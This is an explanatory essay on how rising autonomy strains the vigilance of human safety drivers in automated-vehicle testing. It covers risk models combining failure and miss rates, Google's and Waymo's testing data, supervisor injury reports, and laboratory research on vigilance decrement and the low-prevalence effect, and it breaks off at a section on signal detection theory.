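# How rising autonomy changes the vigilance demands on supervisors in automated vehicle testing

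## What a test supervisor does and why the job changes

Companies that develop automated vehicles test them on public roads with a test supervisor in the driver's seat. The supervisor watches the road and the vehicle, and takes over when the automated driving system (the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task within set conditions) gets something wrong. The industry's names for this job include safety driver, safety operator, in-vehicle fallback test driver and, at Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, autonomous specialist. The law often requires one. California, for example, makes manufacturers test with a safety driver before they test without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

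Early in development the system needs help often and the supervisor is busy. Later the supervisor spends most of a shift watching a vehicle drive correctly. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* says that Uber's system reportedly needed real help once every 13 miles, while Google's project once published a figure of once every 80,000 miles. The two figures probably rest on different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the companies. At an illustrative average speed of 30 miles per hour, 13 miles take 26 minutes and 80,000 miles take about 2,670 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A supervisor at the second rate has to stay ready for an event they may never have experienced.

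### One shift

A supervisor's shift starts with a mission. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, mentions mapping, durability runs, and tests of new hardware and software. A mission can mix manual driving with stretches in which the system, not the supervisor, steers, plans the path and controls the speed.

The supervisor's remaining job is judgement. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 professional supervisors from eight Chinese companies. These supervisors continually assess the risk of the scene, judge whether the system can handle it alone, and take over before the risk becomes an actual danger. To do this, they watch both the traffic and how the vehicle behaves in it. Some also have to watch the road behind, because very cautious software brakes often, which makes rear-end collisions more likely.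 They work alone or with one or more engineers on board, and typically drive for no more than an hour before a break.

At Waymo, a supervisor can take control by pressing a button on the steering wheel, or by steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough. An alert then signals that the supervisor is driving. The force required is hard to set. If the lightest touch is enough, a foot that taps the accelerator over a pothole can switch the system off without the supervisor noticing, leaving nobody driving. A higher threshold delays takeovers that the supervisor intends. Favaro and colleagues describe a second alert that follows when a takeover appears accidental.

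Companies give supervisors different instructions about when to take over. One supervisor whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had instructions to intervene less quickly so that engineers could see what the vehicle would do, while another had orders to step in at the first sign of trouble. Waiting gives engineers better data but leaves the supervisor less time to react. The policy seems to matter little in an emergency, since 21 of the 26 supervisors interviewed said they preferred to take control themselves in risky situations, even if the system might be right.

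The vehicle records each takeover, and engineers search the records for defects. Supervisors add spoken comments, label particular objects or behaviours, and rate how well the vehicle drove. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) describes supervisors as the researchers' eyes and ears.

Supervising a test vehicle has very little in common with ordinary driving. A driver constantly makes small corrections and feels the car respond, which keeps their attention on the road. The supervisor doesn't get this feedback and has to predict what the car will do, even though its behaviour changes with each software release. One of the Chinese supervisors said that engineers usually gave only a rough idea of a new version and did not know when it might malfunction.

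### Why a Level 4 vehicle under test needs a person

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here. Many newer cars on sale have a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises it constantly. A Level 3 system does all the driving in set conditions but hands over to a person when it reaches its limits. A Level 4 system has to bring itself to a safe state without help, for example by pulling over.

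The level describes what the developer designed the system to do. Favaro and colleagues point out that under SAE's standard a Level 4 system keeps its label when a supervisor sits in the vehicle during testing. The California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, takes the same position in its draft rules. The purpose of the test is to find out whether the system works as designed. Until that is established, the supervisor is there to stop the errors that the system cannot handle. The supervisor also cannot count on a warning. The Level 4 vehicles in the Chinese interviews did not ask for a takeover, so the supervisor had to notice when one was needed.

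Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, observes that a supervised test vehicle is hard to distinguish from a Level 2 car with its owner at the wheel, since each has a person watching who should intervene when needed. Both people have the same human limits, but they work under different arrangements. A test supervisor has training, an employer with a takeover policy, and unreleased software to oversee, while the owner has a finished product and perhaps a manual.

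### Failures, misses and lapses of attention

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dangerous failure | An error by the automated driving system that would lead to a crash if nobody intervened |
| Failure rate | Dangerous failures per mile that the system drives |
| Miss | A dangerous failure that the supervisor does not correct, because of not noticing, reacting late or reacting wrongly |
| Miss rate | The share of dangerous failures that end as misses |
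| Disengagement | A switch from automated to manual driving during a test, by the supervisor or by the system |
| Silent failure | A failure that the system does not detect or announce, so the supervisor has to notice it unaided |
| Time budget | The time between the first sign of a failure and the last moment at which an intervention can prevent a crash |
| Planted failure | A fault or test signal that a program introduces on purpose, under controlled conditions, to train supervisors or to measure whether they catch it |

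A failure leads to a crash only if the supervisor also misses it, so the risk depends on how often the system fails and how often the supervisor misses a failure. Disengagement counts measure neither rate. A supervisor who brakes because a cyclist looks unsteady has disengaged the system, even though it might have handled the situation, and a failure that the supervisor never notices produces no disengagement. California has now dropped the measure, and its DMV explains that the old reports covered every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Under the DMV's 2026 rules, reports instead cover cases in which a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This comes closer to a count of dangerous failures, but it still leaves out the ones that nobody caught.

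Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they monitor. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even on a short shift. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it has worked reliably so far. A manager should distinguish these problems because a break reduces time on task but doesn't change how rare failures are or how reliable the system has been.

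Supervisors can also become complacent about one capability at a time. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a car that stops at only half of all stop signs, so its supervisor is ready to brake at each one. If the car has instead stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any supervisor will be ready when it drives through the thousandth. The same supervisor may still watch closely at exit ramps, where the car has struggled.

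Complacency differs from fatigue, drowsiness and distraction because a complacent supervisor may be well rested and watching the road. Fatigue is a worn-down state in which a person performs worse and has little desire to continue the task. Poor sleep or a monotonous task can cause it. Drowsiness is the progression towards sleep, visible in slow blinks and drooping eyelids. Distraction is attention to something else, such as a phone. In practice these conditions overlap, and Favaro and colleagues note that drowsy drivers tend to look for stimulation and so become distracted. A driver monitoring system (cameras and software that track the supervisor's eyes and head) can detect closed or averted eyes. It is much less able to detect complacency in someone who is looking straight at a hazard and expects the car to deal with it.

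### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone tested an automated car in city traffic. Writing mainly about industrial process plants, she argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. Both tasks get harder as the automation gets better.

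Manual skill fades without use, particularly the feel for when and how strongly to act. An expert who has spent months watching is partly a beginner again, yet must take over when something has gone wrong and unusual action is needed. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, so has very little information to go on if they must act at once. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

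Operators also struggle to monitor automation. Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also stop checking controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Labelling tasks meant to keep test supervisors alert may fail for the same reason. It is also odd that a company installs automation because it outperforms the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working.

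Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most operator training. Frequent alarms at least give operators practice. Some guidance for road testing has suggested the opposite. Favaro and colleagues warn about recommended practices under which test drivers of late-stage prototypes, who have less to do, may need less specialised training than test drivers of early ones.

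A test supervisor on a city street has more to look at than an operator watching a steady dial in a process plant, even if failures are rare, but has less time to respond. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was usable where a plant could be left for several minutes. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Koopman estimates that automated driving can go from normal to a fatal crash in seconds. By Bainbridge's standard, a human supervisor is a poor last defence against the fastest failures, yet road testing relies on one. Strauch (2017), a retired member of the US transport accident investigation agency, found that the issues Bainbridge raised were still unresolved three and a half decades later.

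A better system also fails less often, so it doesn't necessarily make a test more dangerous overall. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that there may be a "valley of danger" between cruise control, which keeps drivers alert because it needs correction every few miles, and a system good enough to need no supervisor. Whether the valley exists depends on how fast the share of failures that supervisors miss rises as failures become rarer.

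### Google's employee trial, 2012–2013

Google saw the problem in its own cars. In the autumn of 2012, the project invited employees from outside the team to use its Lexus test vehicles on the freeway part of their commute, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had two hours of training on what the system could and could not do, knew that it was experimental and that cameras were filming them, and signed a promise to pay attention the whole time. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, later said that 140 employees had tested the cars (Vanian, *How Google Tests Self-Driving Cars*, 2016), which is probably the size of this trial.

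The footage showed people absorbed in their phones or keeping their hands off the wheel for long stretches. Some had microsleeps, and some slept for extended periods. One participant turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for a laptop. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes, and say the effects were evident within two weeks. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that the company stopped developing features that needed a driver to take over in dangerous situations.

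The trial is strong evidence that a briefing, a signature and a camera are not enough to keep people watching. The gap between the two percentages is harder to interpret, because a longer session gives more opportunity for at least one lapse even if attention never declines. Suppose, for illustration, that short sessions lasted 10 minutes and long ones 40, with the same 11% chance of a lapse in every ten minutes. About 37% of the long sessions would then contain a lapse, so length alone would explain a good part of the gap, though not all of it. People with long commutes may also have been more tired to begin with. The published figures include no comparison with the same people driving by hand, and they count behaviour, not failures that people missed. Waymo also has a stake in the result, since it uses the trial to explain why it builds Level 4 systems.

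The participants were also commuters, and they used a system that only handled lane keeping and speed on freeways. The professional supervisors in the Chinese interviews had trained for weeks or months and passed several assessments, and eight of them said an accident could bring punishment or dismissal. An employer can also forbid phones and check the cameras. Favaro and colleagues distinguish the deliberate behaviour in some of the trial footage from the unintended lapses that mostly concern them in testing today.

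Professional supervisors' reports about themselves suggest the opposite of what the trial found. Chu and colleagues interviewed 26 supervisors, and 24 said that supervising took much more attention than driving. Few mentioned any decline over time, and some felt that their focus improved as a drive went on. The researchers suggest several reasons, including the short driving periods, the unpredictable city streets and the supervisors' fear for their own safety. They also acknowledge that people in this job might not want to admit to lapses. Favaro and colleagues note that vigilance can drop well before a person feels sleepy, so supervisors may also be unaware of their lapses.

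## Estimating risk from vehicle failures and supervisor misses

Supervisors' own impressions of their attention can't tell a program how dangerous its testing is. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the vehicle and its supervisor as one combined system and calculate its risk from the failure rate and the miss rate:

crash rate from system failures = failure rate × miss rate

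For illustration, if a system has one dangerous failure per 1,000 miles and the supervisor misses 1% of these failures, the vehicle crashes once per 100,000 miles. This calculation follows from the definitions of the two rates. Koopman and Osyk also claim that the miss rate rises as failures become rarer, which could be wrong. If the miss rate stayed the same, halving the failure rate would always halve the crash rate.

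A program that uses the formula should multiply the failure rate by the miss rate separately for each set of driving conditions, then add up the results, weighted by miles. Suppose a program drives half its miles at night. The system fails 10 times per million miles by day and 190 times at night, and supervisors miss 2% of failures by day and 20% at night. Multiplying the averages, 100 failures per million miles and an 11% miss rate, gives 11 crashes per million miles. The true figure is about 19, because most failures happen at night, when supervisors miss a larger share of them.

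The product also leaves out some crashes. Other drivers hit test vehicles that are driving correctly, and a supervisor can cause a crash by taking over clumsily when nothing is wrong. Koopman and Osyk write only that the total includes this product.

### Five regions of failure frequency

Koopman and Osyk divide the path from an immature system to a mature one into five regions. They set no numerical boundaries.

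| Region | How often the system fails | The supervisor's situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequently and dangerously | The vehicle tries to leave the road every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and the vehicle should not be on a public road at all. |
| 2 | Moderately often | Another failure is likely within seconds or minutes, so the supervisor stays attentive. The main risks are a badly chosen or badly executed response and, eventually, fatigue. |
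| 3 | Infrequently | The supervisor may lose focus and lose track of the traffic, then respond late or wrongly. |
| 4 | Very infrequently, with the system detecting most of its own failures | A warning can bring back even a fairly inattentive supervisor, if it comes early enough. |
| 5 | Essentially never | The supervisor is there in case this belief is wrong. It is hard to judge how well they would do. |

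The miss rate probably rises steadily from region 1 to region 5, but Koopman and Osyk consider region 3 the most dangerous. Risk is lower when failures are moderately frequent, because the supervisor catches nearly all of them, and when failures almost never happen, because there is very little to miss. In region 3, failures are infrequent enough that long stretches of good driving make the supervisor unreliable, but still frequent enough to cause crashes. They call this the "valley of degraded supervision", which is much the same idea as the valley of danger in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*.

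A system belongs in region 4 only if it rarely fails and alerts the supervisor when it does. A vehicle that never issues a takeover request, like those described in the Chinese interviews, can fail very rarely and still leave its supervisor with the problem of region 3, although fewer failures mean fewer chances to crash.

The depth of the valley varies by program. Koopman and Osyk draw two hypothetical curves, one for a vehicle that is easier to supervise and one for a vehicle that is harder. The supervised vehicle becomes less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver only on the harder curve. They warn that relaxing supervision as the system matures is intuitive but dangerous. They would tighten training and alertness checks as failures go from moderately frequent to infrequent. They think the problem eases only once the system alone is nearly as safe as a human driver.

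### A worked example

The figures in this table are illustrative. They follow one program through three stages, with each supervisor covering 100 miles a shift.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per dangerous failure | 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Shifts per failure for one supervisor | 1 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Miss rate | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| Failures per million miles | 10,000 | 200 | 2 |
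| Failures caught per million miles | 9,990 | 180 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Miles per crash | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the early stage, a supervisor deals with a failure on every shift. In the middle stage, a supervisor who works five shifts a week sees one about every ten weeks. In the late stage, a failure occurs about once every 5,000 shifts, or about 20 years of full-time work, so most supervisors will leave the job without seeing one.

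The crash rate doubled between the early and middle stages, even though the engineers made the system 50 times more reliable. By the late stage, the supervisor missed half of all failures, but the vehicle crashed a tenth as often as at the start.

In the middle stage, successful takeovers fall 98%, from 9,990 to 180 per million miles, while crashes double. A manager who tracked only successful takeovers would see nothing wrong. Takeovers become rarer both when the system improves and when the supervisor misses more failures, and the manager couldn't tell which had happened from the count alone.

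Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against using the trend in disengagements to decide whether a vehicle is safe. They think, for reasons much like Bainbridge's, that a better system most likely makes drivers less able to step in when needed. They also point out that even when disengagements are trending down, a single software update could sharply raise the failure rate, and a forecast based on past data would not reflect this until the next failure.

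The crash rates can be roughly compared with those of human drivers. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. That was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, so human drivers had roughly one such crash per 250,000 miles. The early stage would then be about two and a half times as dangerous as ordinary driving, the middle stage five times, and the late stage a quarter as dangerous. This comparison makes the test vehicle look safer than it is, because the human figure counts crashes from every cause, while the model counts only those that begin with a system failure. However, some of the model's crashes might be too minor to report, which would have the opposite effect.

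The public's exposure also depends on how far the fleet drives. A small program driving 200,000 miles in the early stage would have two crashes on average. A large program driving 6 million miles in the late stage would have six, even though its crash rate is one-tenth as high.

### When a better system raises the risk

The crash rate rises when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. From the early to the middle stage, failures become 50 times rarer but the miss rate increases 100-fold, so the crash rate doubles. From the middle to the late stage, failures become 100 times rarer and the miss rate increases fivefold, so the crash rate falls by a factor of 20.

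A simple formula makes the condition more general. Let *f* be the failure rate and suppose the miss rate follows

miss rate = *k* × *f*⁻ᵃ

where *k* is a constant and *a* describes how strongly the miss rate responds to rarity. If *a* is 0, rarity makes no difference. If *a* is 1, halving the failure rate doubles the miss rate. Multiplying by the failure rate gives

crash rate = *f* × *k* × *f*⁻ᵃ = *k* × *f*¹⁻ᵃ

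As the failure rate *f* falls, the crash rate falls if *a* is below 1, stays the same if *a* equals 1, and rises if *a* is above 1, because the exponent 1 − *a* is then negative. In the example, *a* is about 1.18 between the early and middle stages and about 0.35 between the middle and late stages.

Supervisors can therefore get much worse at catching failures while the test gets safer. If *a* is 0.5 and the system fails 100 times less often, the supervisor misses ten times the share of failures, but the vehicle crashes a tenth as often. The prevalence effect is a reason to expect *a* to be above 0. The valley can exist only if *a* is above 1 over some stretch of development, which is a much stronger claim. Koopman and Osyk's curves use hypothetical data, so they illustrate that possibility but don't establish it.

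The rise also has to end, because the crash rate from system failures can't exceed the failure rate, even if the supervisor misses every failure. In the example, once the system fails less than once per 50,000 miles, the vehicle is safer than it was in the middle stage, even with the supervisor asleep. If the miss rate kept growing as it did between the early and middle stages, the supervisor would miss every failure once failures fell to about one per 35,000 miles. The crash rate would peak there and then fall in proportion to the failure rate.

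A supervisor who misses 10% of failures can get at most ten times worse, so cutting the system's failure rate by more than a factor of ten is certain to reduce the crash rate. But one who misses only 0.1% can get a thousand times worse, so programs with an excellent record of catching failures have the most to lose if their supervisors become less vigilant as the system improves.

### Waymo's test miles in 2019

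*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives real figures for a mature program. They cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove with supervisors around Phoenix during 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour.

Waymo simulated what would have happened after each disengagement if the supervisor had left the system on. The simulation began with the vehicle's recorded position and speed and used the software version running at the time. If the simulated vehicle overlapped with another road user's recorded path, Waymo used a model of human reactions to predict how that person would have braked or swerved. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a contact.

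Only 29 disengagements led to simulated contact, or about one for every 210,000 miles. These were less than 0.1% of all disengagements, so there must have been more than 29,000 in total, or at least one every 210 miles. Many were probably routine, because Waymo counted every switch out of automated mode. At an illustrative 100 miles a shift, a supervisor would take back control at least once every two or three shifts but would prevent a contact only once in about 2,100 shifts, which is more than eight years of work. A supervisor can therefore take over often and still get almost no practice at preventing a crash.

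In the same data, 18 of the 47 dangerous events (38%) were actual contacts, but this percentage shouldn't be used as the rate at which supervisors missed dangerous events. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo vehicle, and one of the 18 involved a vehicle with no supervisor. Nearly all 47 events also involved an error by another road user, so it isn't clear how many of them count as failures of the system.

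Even a perfect record would leave a lot of doubt about how often supervisors miss failures. Suppose all 29 simulated contacts were dangerous failures and supervisors missed none. If their true miss rate were 10%, they would still catch all 29 about one time in 20. So 6 million miles of driving is barely enough to rule out a miss rate of 10%, and a better estimate will require planted failures.

The number 29 is also uncertain. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as informative but not definitive. Their reaction model gives one fixed response to each situation, but real drivers vary, and a slightly slower reaction can turn a near miss into a collision.

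### Why the remaining failures may be harder to catch

The miss rate can rise even if the supervisor's attention never drops. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this with a machine as the supervisor. A neural network drove a simulated car while a separate safety monitor used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at several points in its training and had each version drive until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each crash with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds and counted how many crashes it prevented.

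Training the driving network further sometimes made the monitor less effective. In some cases the network itself drove more safely, but the car as a whole became less safe. The researchers attribute this to a better driver leaving fewer hazards, but more of them being of kinds the monitor can't handle. Boredom can't be the cause, because the monitor is a machine. Their car was primitive and they stopped its training early, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would happen in a real vehicle.

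Something similar may well happen with human supervisors. Engineers learn of many defects from takeovers, so they are likely to first fix the failures that people catch easily.

In an illustrative calculation, a system has 900 obvious failures per million miles, of which the supervisor misses 1%, and 20 subtle ones, of which the supervisor misses half. If every missed failure causes a crash, that makes 9 + 10 = 19 crashes. An update that removes 800 of the obvious failures raises the overall miss rate from 2% to 9% but reduces crashes to 11. If the same update also adds 20 new subtle failures, total failures still fall from 920 to 140, but crashes rise from 19 to 21.

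Removing failures can't raise the crash rate if the supervisor remains just as good at catching each kind that is left. If the crash rate rises after an update, either the supervisor has become worse at catching some kind of failure or the update has made some kind more common. A manager needs to know which has happened, because better rest or training for supervisors may solve the first problem, while the second may require withdrawing the update.

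Measuring the failure rate and the miss rate separately takes far less driving than waiting for enough crashes to measure the crash rate directly. But Terrosi and colleagues note that every change to the driving software invalidates the old estimate of how well the monitor performs, so a miss rate measured on last year's software may no longer apply to this year's.

### Sudden braking and injured supervisors

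Test vehicles also make many errors that would never cause a crash, and these affect what supervisors learn to expect. On 27 August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for people who supervise test vehicles at Waymo and at Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, puts the total at 24 or more injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025.

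Transdev, a contractor that employs supervisors for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One supervisor in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the vehicle braked for no known reason. Zoox supervisors described repeated hard braking, sometimes for debris that wasn't there. In other cases, an internal fault shut down the whole automated system and the vehicle stopped abruptly.

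Some of the braking was justified. Richman describes a Waymo vehicle that braked so hard for children in its path that the supervisor needed 175 days off work. Keeping one's hands near the wheel, ready to take over, also carries a risk. In another incident, a Waymo vehicle seemed to reverse without warning, and the spinning steering wheel caught the supervisor's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

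The injury numbers don't show whether the vehicles are getting better or worse. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies expanded into new cities and drove more test miles, but the outlets give no injury rate per mile. The data are also incomplete because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow, as Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* points out. Waymo responded that safety is its main priority and cited its tens of millions of miles with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal relative to the millions of miles it had driven.

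The reports matter for the risk model because they describe several kinds of event that feel alike from the driver's seat. Braking for imaginary debris is an error, but on an empty road it endangers only the people in the vehicle. Braking for children is correct. A shutdown is a failure that the system has detected itself. The supervisor is mainly there to catch silent failures, such as a vehicle not braking when it should, and none of these events is one. Vehicles that brake too readily can also fail to brake when they should. BGR mentions a Waymo recall over vehicles that failed to stop for school buses.

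Frequent false braking might help or hinder supervisors. It breaks up the monotony and reminds them that the system makes mistakes, so they may miss fewer failures than the rarity of dangerous ones would suggest. But it could also prepare them for the wrong error. Suppose a vehicle brakes for nothing once a shift and fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 5,000 shifts. By the time it fails to brake, the supervisor has seen thousands of false brakings and perhaps no missed ones, and may be ready to press the accelerator instead of the brake. A program can't tell which effect is stronger from the injury reports, or from Koopman and Osyk's model as long as the model treats failure as a single rate. It would have to estimate the miss rate separately for each kind of failure.

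False braking isn't always harmless to other people. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after two reports of its vehicles braking suddenly and motorcycles running into them from behind, according to The Washington Times (2024). Engineers have good reason to eliminate false braking, but an update that does so can make the ride smoother without making dangerous failures rarer. If the false braking had been keeping supervisors alert, the miss rate would then rise with no fall in the failure rate to offset it. A program should therefore check its supervisors again even after an update that seems only to improve comfort.

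## How well people notice rare failures

Koopman and Osyk's valley of degraded supervision is based on hypothetical curves, but psychologists have measured how well people detect rare events since the 1940s. They have tested how detection changes when people watch for longer, when the events become rarer, and when the automation has been more reliable. In a test vehicle, all of these tend to change together, so a manager whose supervisors start missing failures can't tell from road tests alone which change caused it.

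### Time on task

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, which *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes. People watched a clock hand move in regular steps over a blank background and reported the occasional double jump. During a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In other experiments, most of the decline came even earlier, within the first 15 minutes according to *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving.

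For *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton used a driving simulator to test vigilance in a more realistic task than watching a clock hand. Participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They rated the task as demanding and stressful.

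Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later experiment in which the same team tested 60 licensed drivers. The car drove itself at 60 miles per hour along a straight road in fog, passing a stopped car at an intersection every two or four seconds. Each stopped car was visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out into the lane, and the automation could not detect it. Participants pressed a button when they saw a car sticking out.

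Even in the first ten minutes, the best group caught only about 88% of the dangerous cars. By the last ten minutes, detection had fallen by about a fifth in the most demanding version and by 6% or 7% in the easiest. Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second ten minutes. People also missed more when the cars came faster and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on.

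These are large losses for a short drive, but the task resembles Mackworth's clock more than a city street. The participants, mostly students earning course credit, saw 600 or 1,200 identical grey cars, with a dangerous one roughly every minute. A test supervisor looks at a far more varied scene, has longer than a third of a second, and may wait weeks for a dangerous failure.

The decline isn't entirely due to automation, because people who drive by hand also get tired. Greenlee's team later gave the same kind of 40-minute task to drivers in manual and automated cars. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell in both groups, but only the people in the automated car became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports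 that the manual drivers did not decline at all. In both accounts, the people who only monitored did worse.

Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulator by hand for an hour and monitor it for another hour. Brain activity and eye closure showed more fatigue during monitoring, and fatigue grew over time in both conditions. But the researchers did not measure missed failures during monitoring.

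In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave people a detection task while they drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that their performance declined more with the Level 2 system on than in manual driving, and that the size of the decline varied considerably between the cars. This makes it less likely that the effect is an artefact of simulators. It also suggests that vehicle design matters, so a program shouldn't assume that its own supervisors' performance will decline at the rate found in someone else's car.

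The research provides very little evidence about a full working day. McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on vigilance in partly automated driving. Only two used real roads, and no drive lasted longer than an hour. Nine of the papers relied on a single critical event, which can show whether one group reacted later than another but not how one person's detection changes during a drive. If the laboratory timing carries over, most of the decline could happen within the hour that the Chinese supervisors typically drive before a break.

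### Rarity

A shorter stint wouldn't help a supervisor who misses failures only because they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* traces vision research on this problem to 2005 work by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

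A momentary lapse of attention can't easily explain that result. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical image stays in view until the person chooses to move on. Although people searching for rare targets could look for longer, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they decide sooner that nothing is there and look at fewer of the objects in each image.

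In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested whether the same thing happens with road hazards. They showed licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Each hazard clip ended just as the driver who recorded it began to react, so participants couldn't use the braking or swerving as a clue. Sixteen people took part in each version of the experiment, except the last, which had 32.

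| Version of the experiment | Missed when hazards were more common | Missed when hazards were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | 18.2% (hazard in 50% of clips) | 39.7% (hazard in 4%) |
| No feedback on individual answers | 23.6% (50%) | 26.6% (4%) |
| Feedback only after a missed hazard | 16.1% (50%) | 25.6% (4%) |
| Full feedback, with a chance to correct each answer | 18.0% (50%) | 34.1% (4%) |
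| Full feedback, with rarer hazards | 36.6% (10%) | 56.9% (1%) |

The effect persisted when people could correct their answers, so it wasn't just a habit of pressing the "no hazard" key. In the versions with full feedback, 54 of 64 people missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer. Half of the participants in the last version read a warning that people often miss rare events, but it made no detectable difference. The 57% figure is imprecise because each person saw only five hazards at that rate, so a single miss changed their score by 20 percentage points.

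Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined these results with 48 other drivers' danger ratings of the same videos. People were more likely to report the more dangerous events, but at every level of danger they were less likely to report an event when hazards were rare.

Without feedback, the difference between rare and common hazards was small enough to be due to chance. People who hear "correct" after hundreds of "no hazard" answers learn that this answer is usually right. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers on the road mostly give themselves feedback of the form "I did not need to brake", which may make them slower to respond to a real hazard. A test program can strengthen this effect if engineers routinely tell supervisors that the system would have coped without them. The supervisors then learn about their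 unnecessary takeovers, but may hear nothing about missed failures in which another road user happened to avoid a collision.

These results also bear on whether frequent false braking keeps supervisors ready for rarer, more dangerous failures, which the injury reports from Waymo and Zoox left open. In a simulator study with 40 adults, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?*, half of the participants met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met the reverse. Kosovicheva and colleagues report that people were slower to detect whichever type was rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried to improve detection of rare targets by adding common ones to the search, but this didn't work. Frequent false braking may therefore keep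 supervisors awake, but it probably won't lead them to expect that the vehicle will fail to brake when it should.

These results also give a rough estimate of *a*, the exponent for how strongly the miss rate responds to rarity. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and misses four times as common, so *a* is about 0.35. For the road clips, it is about 0.3 between 50% and 4%, and about 0.2 between 10% and 1%. The valley occurs only if *a* is above 1, so if supervisors responded to rarity as these participants did, every improvement in the system would make testing safer.

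But participants in the road experiments missed at least 16% of hazards from the start, so they had less room to get worse than a supervisor who starts out catching nearly all of them.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a supervisor might miss a failure. The supervisor may be unable to tell it apart from normal driving, or may see a difference but want stronger evidence before acting.

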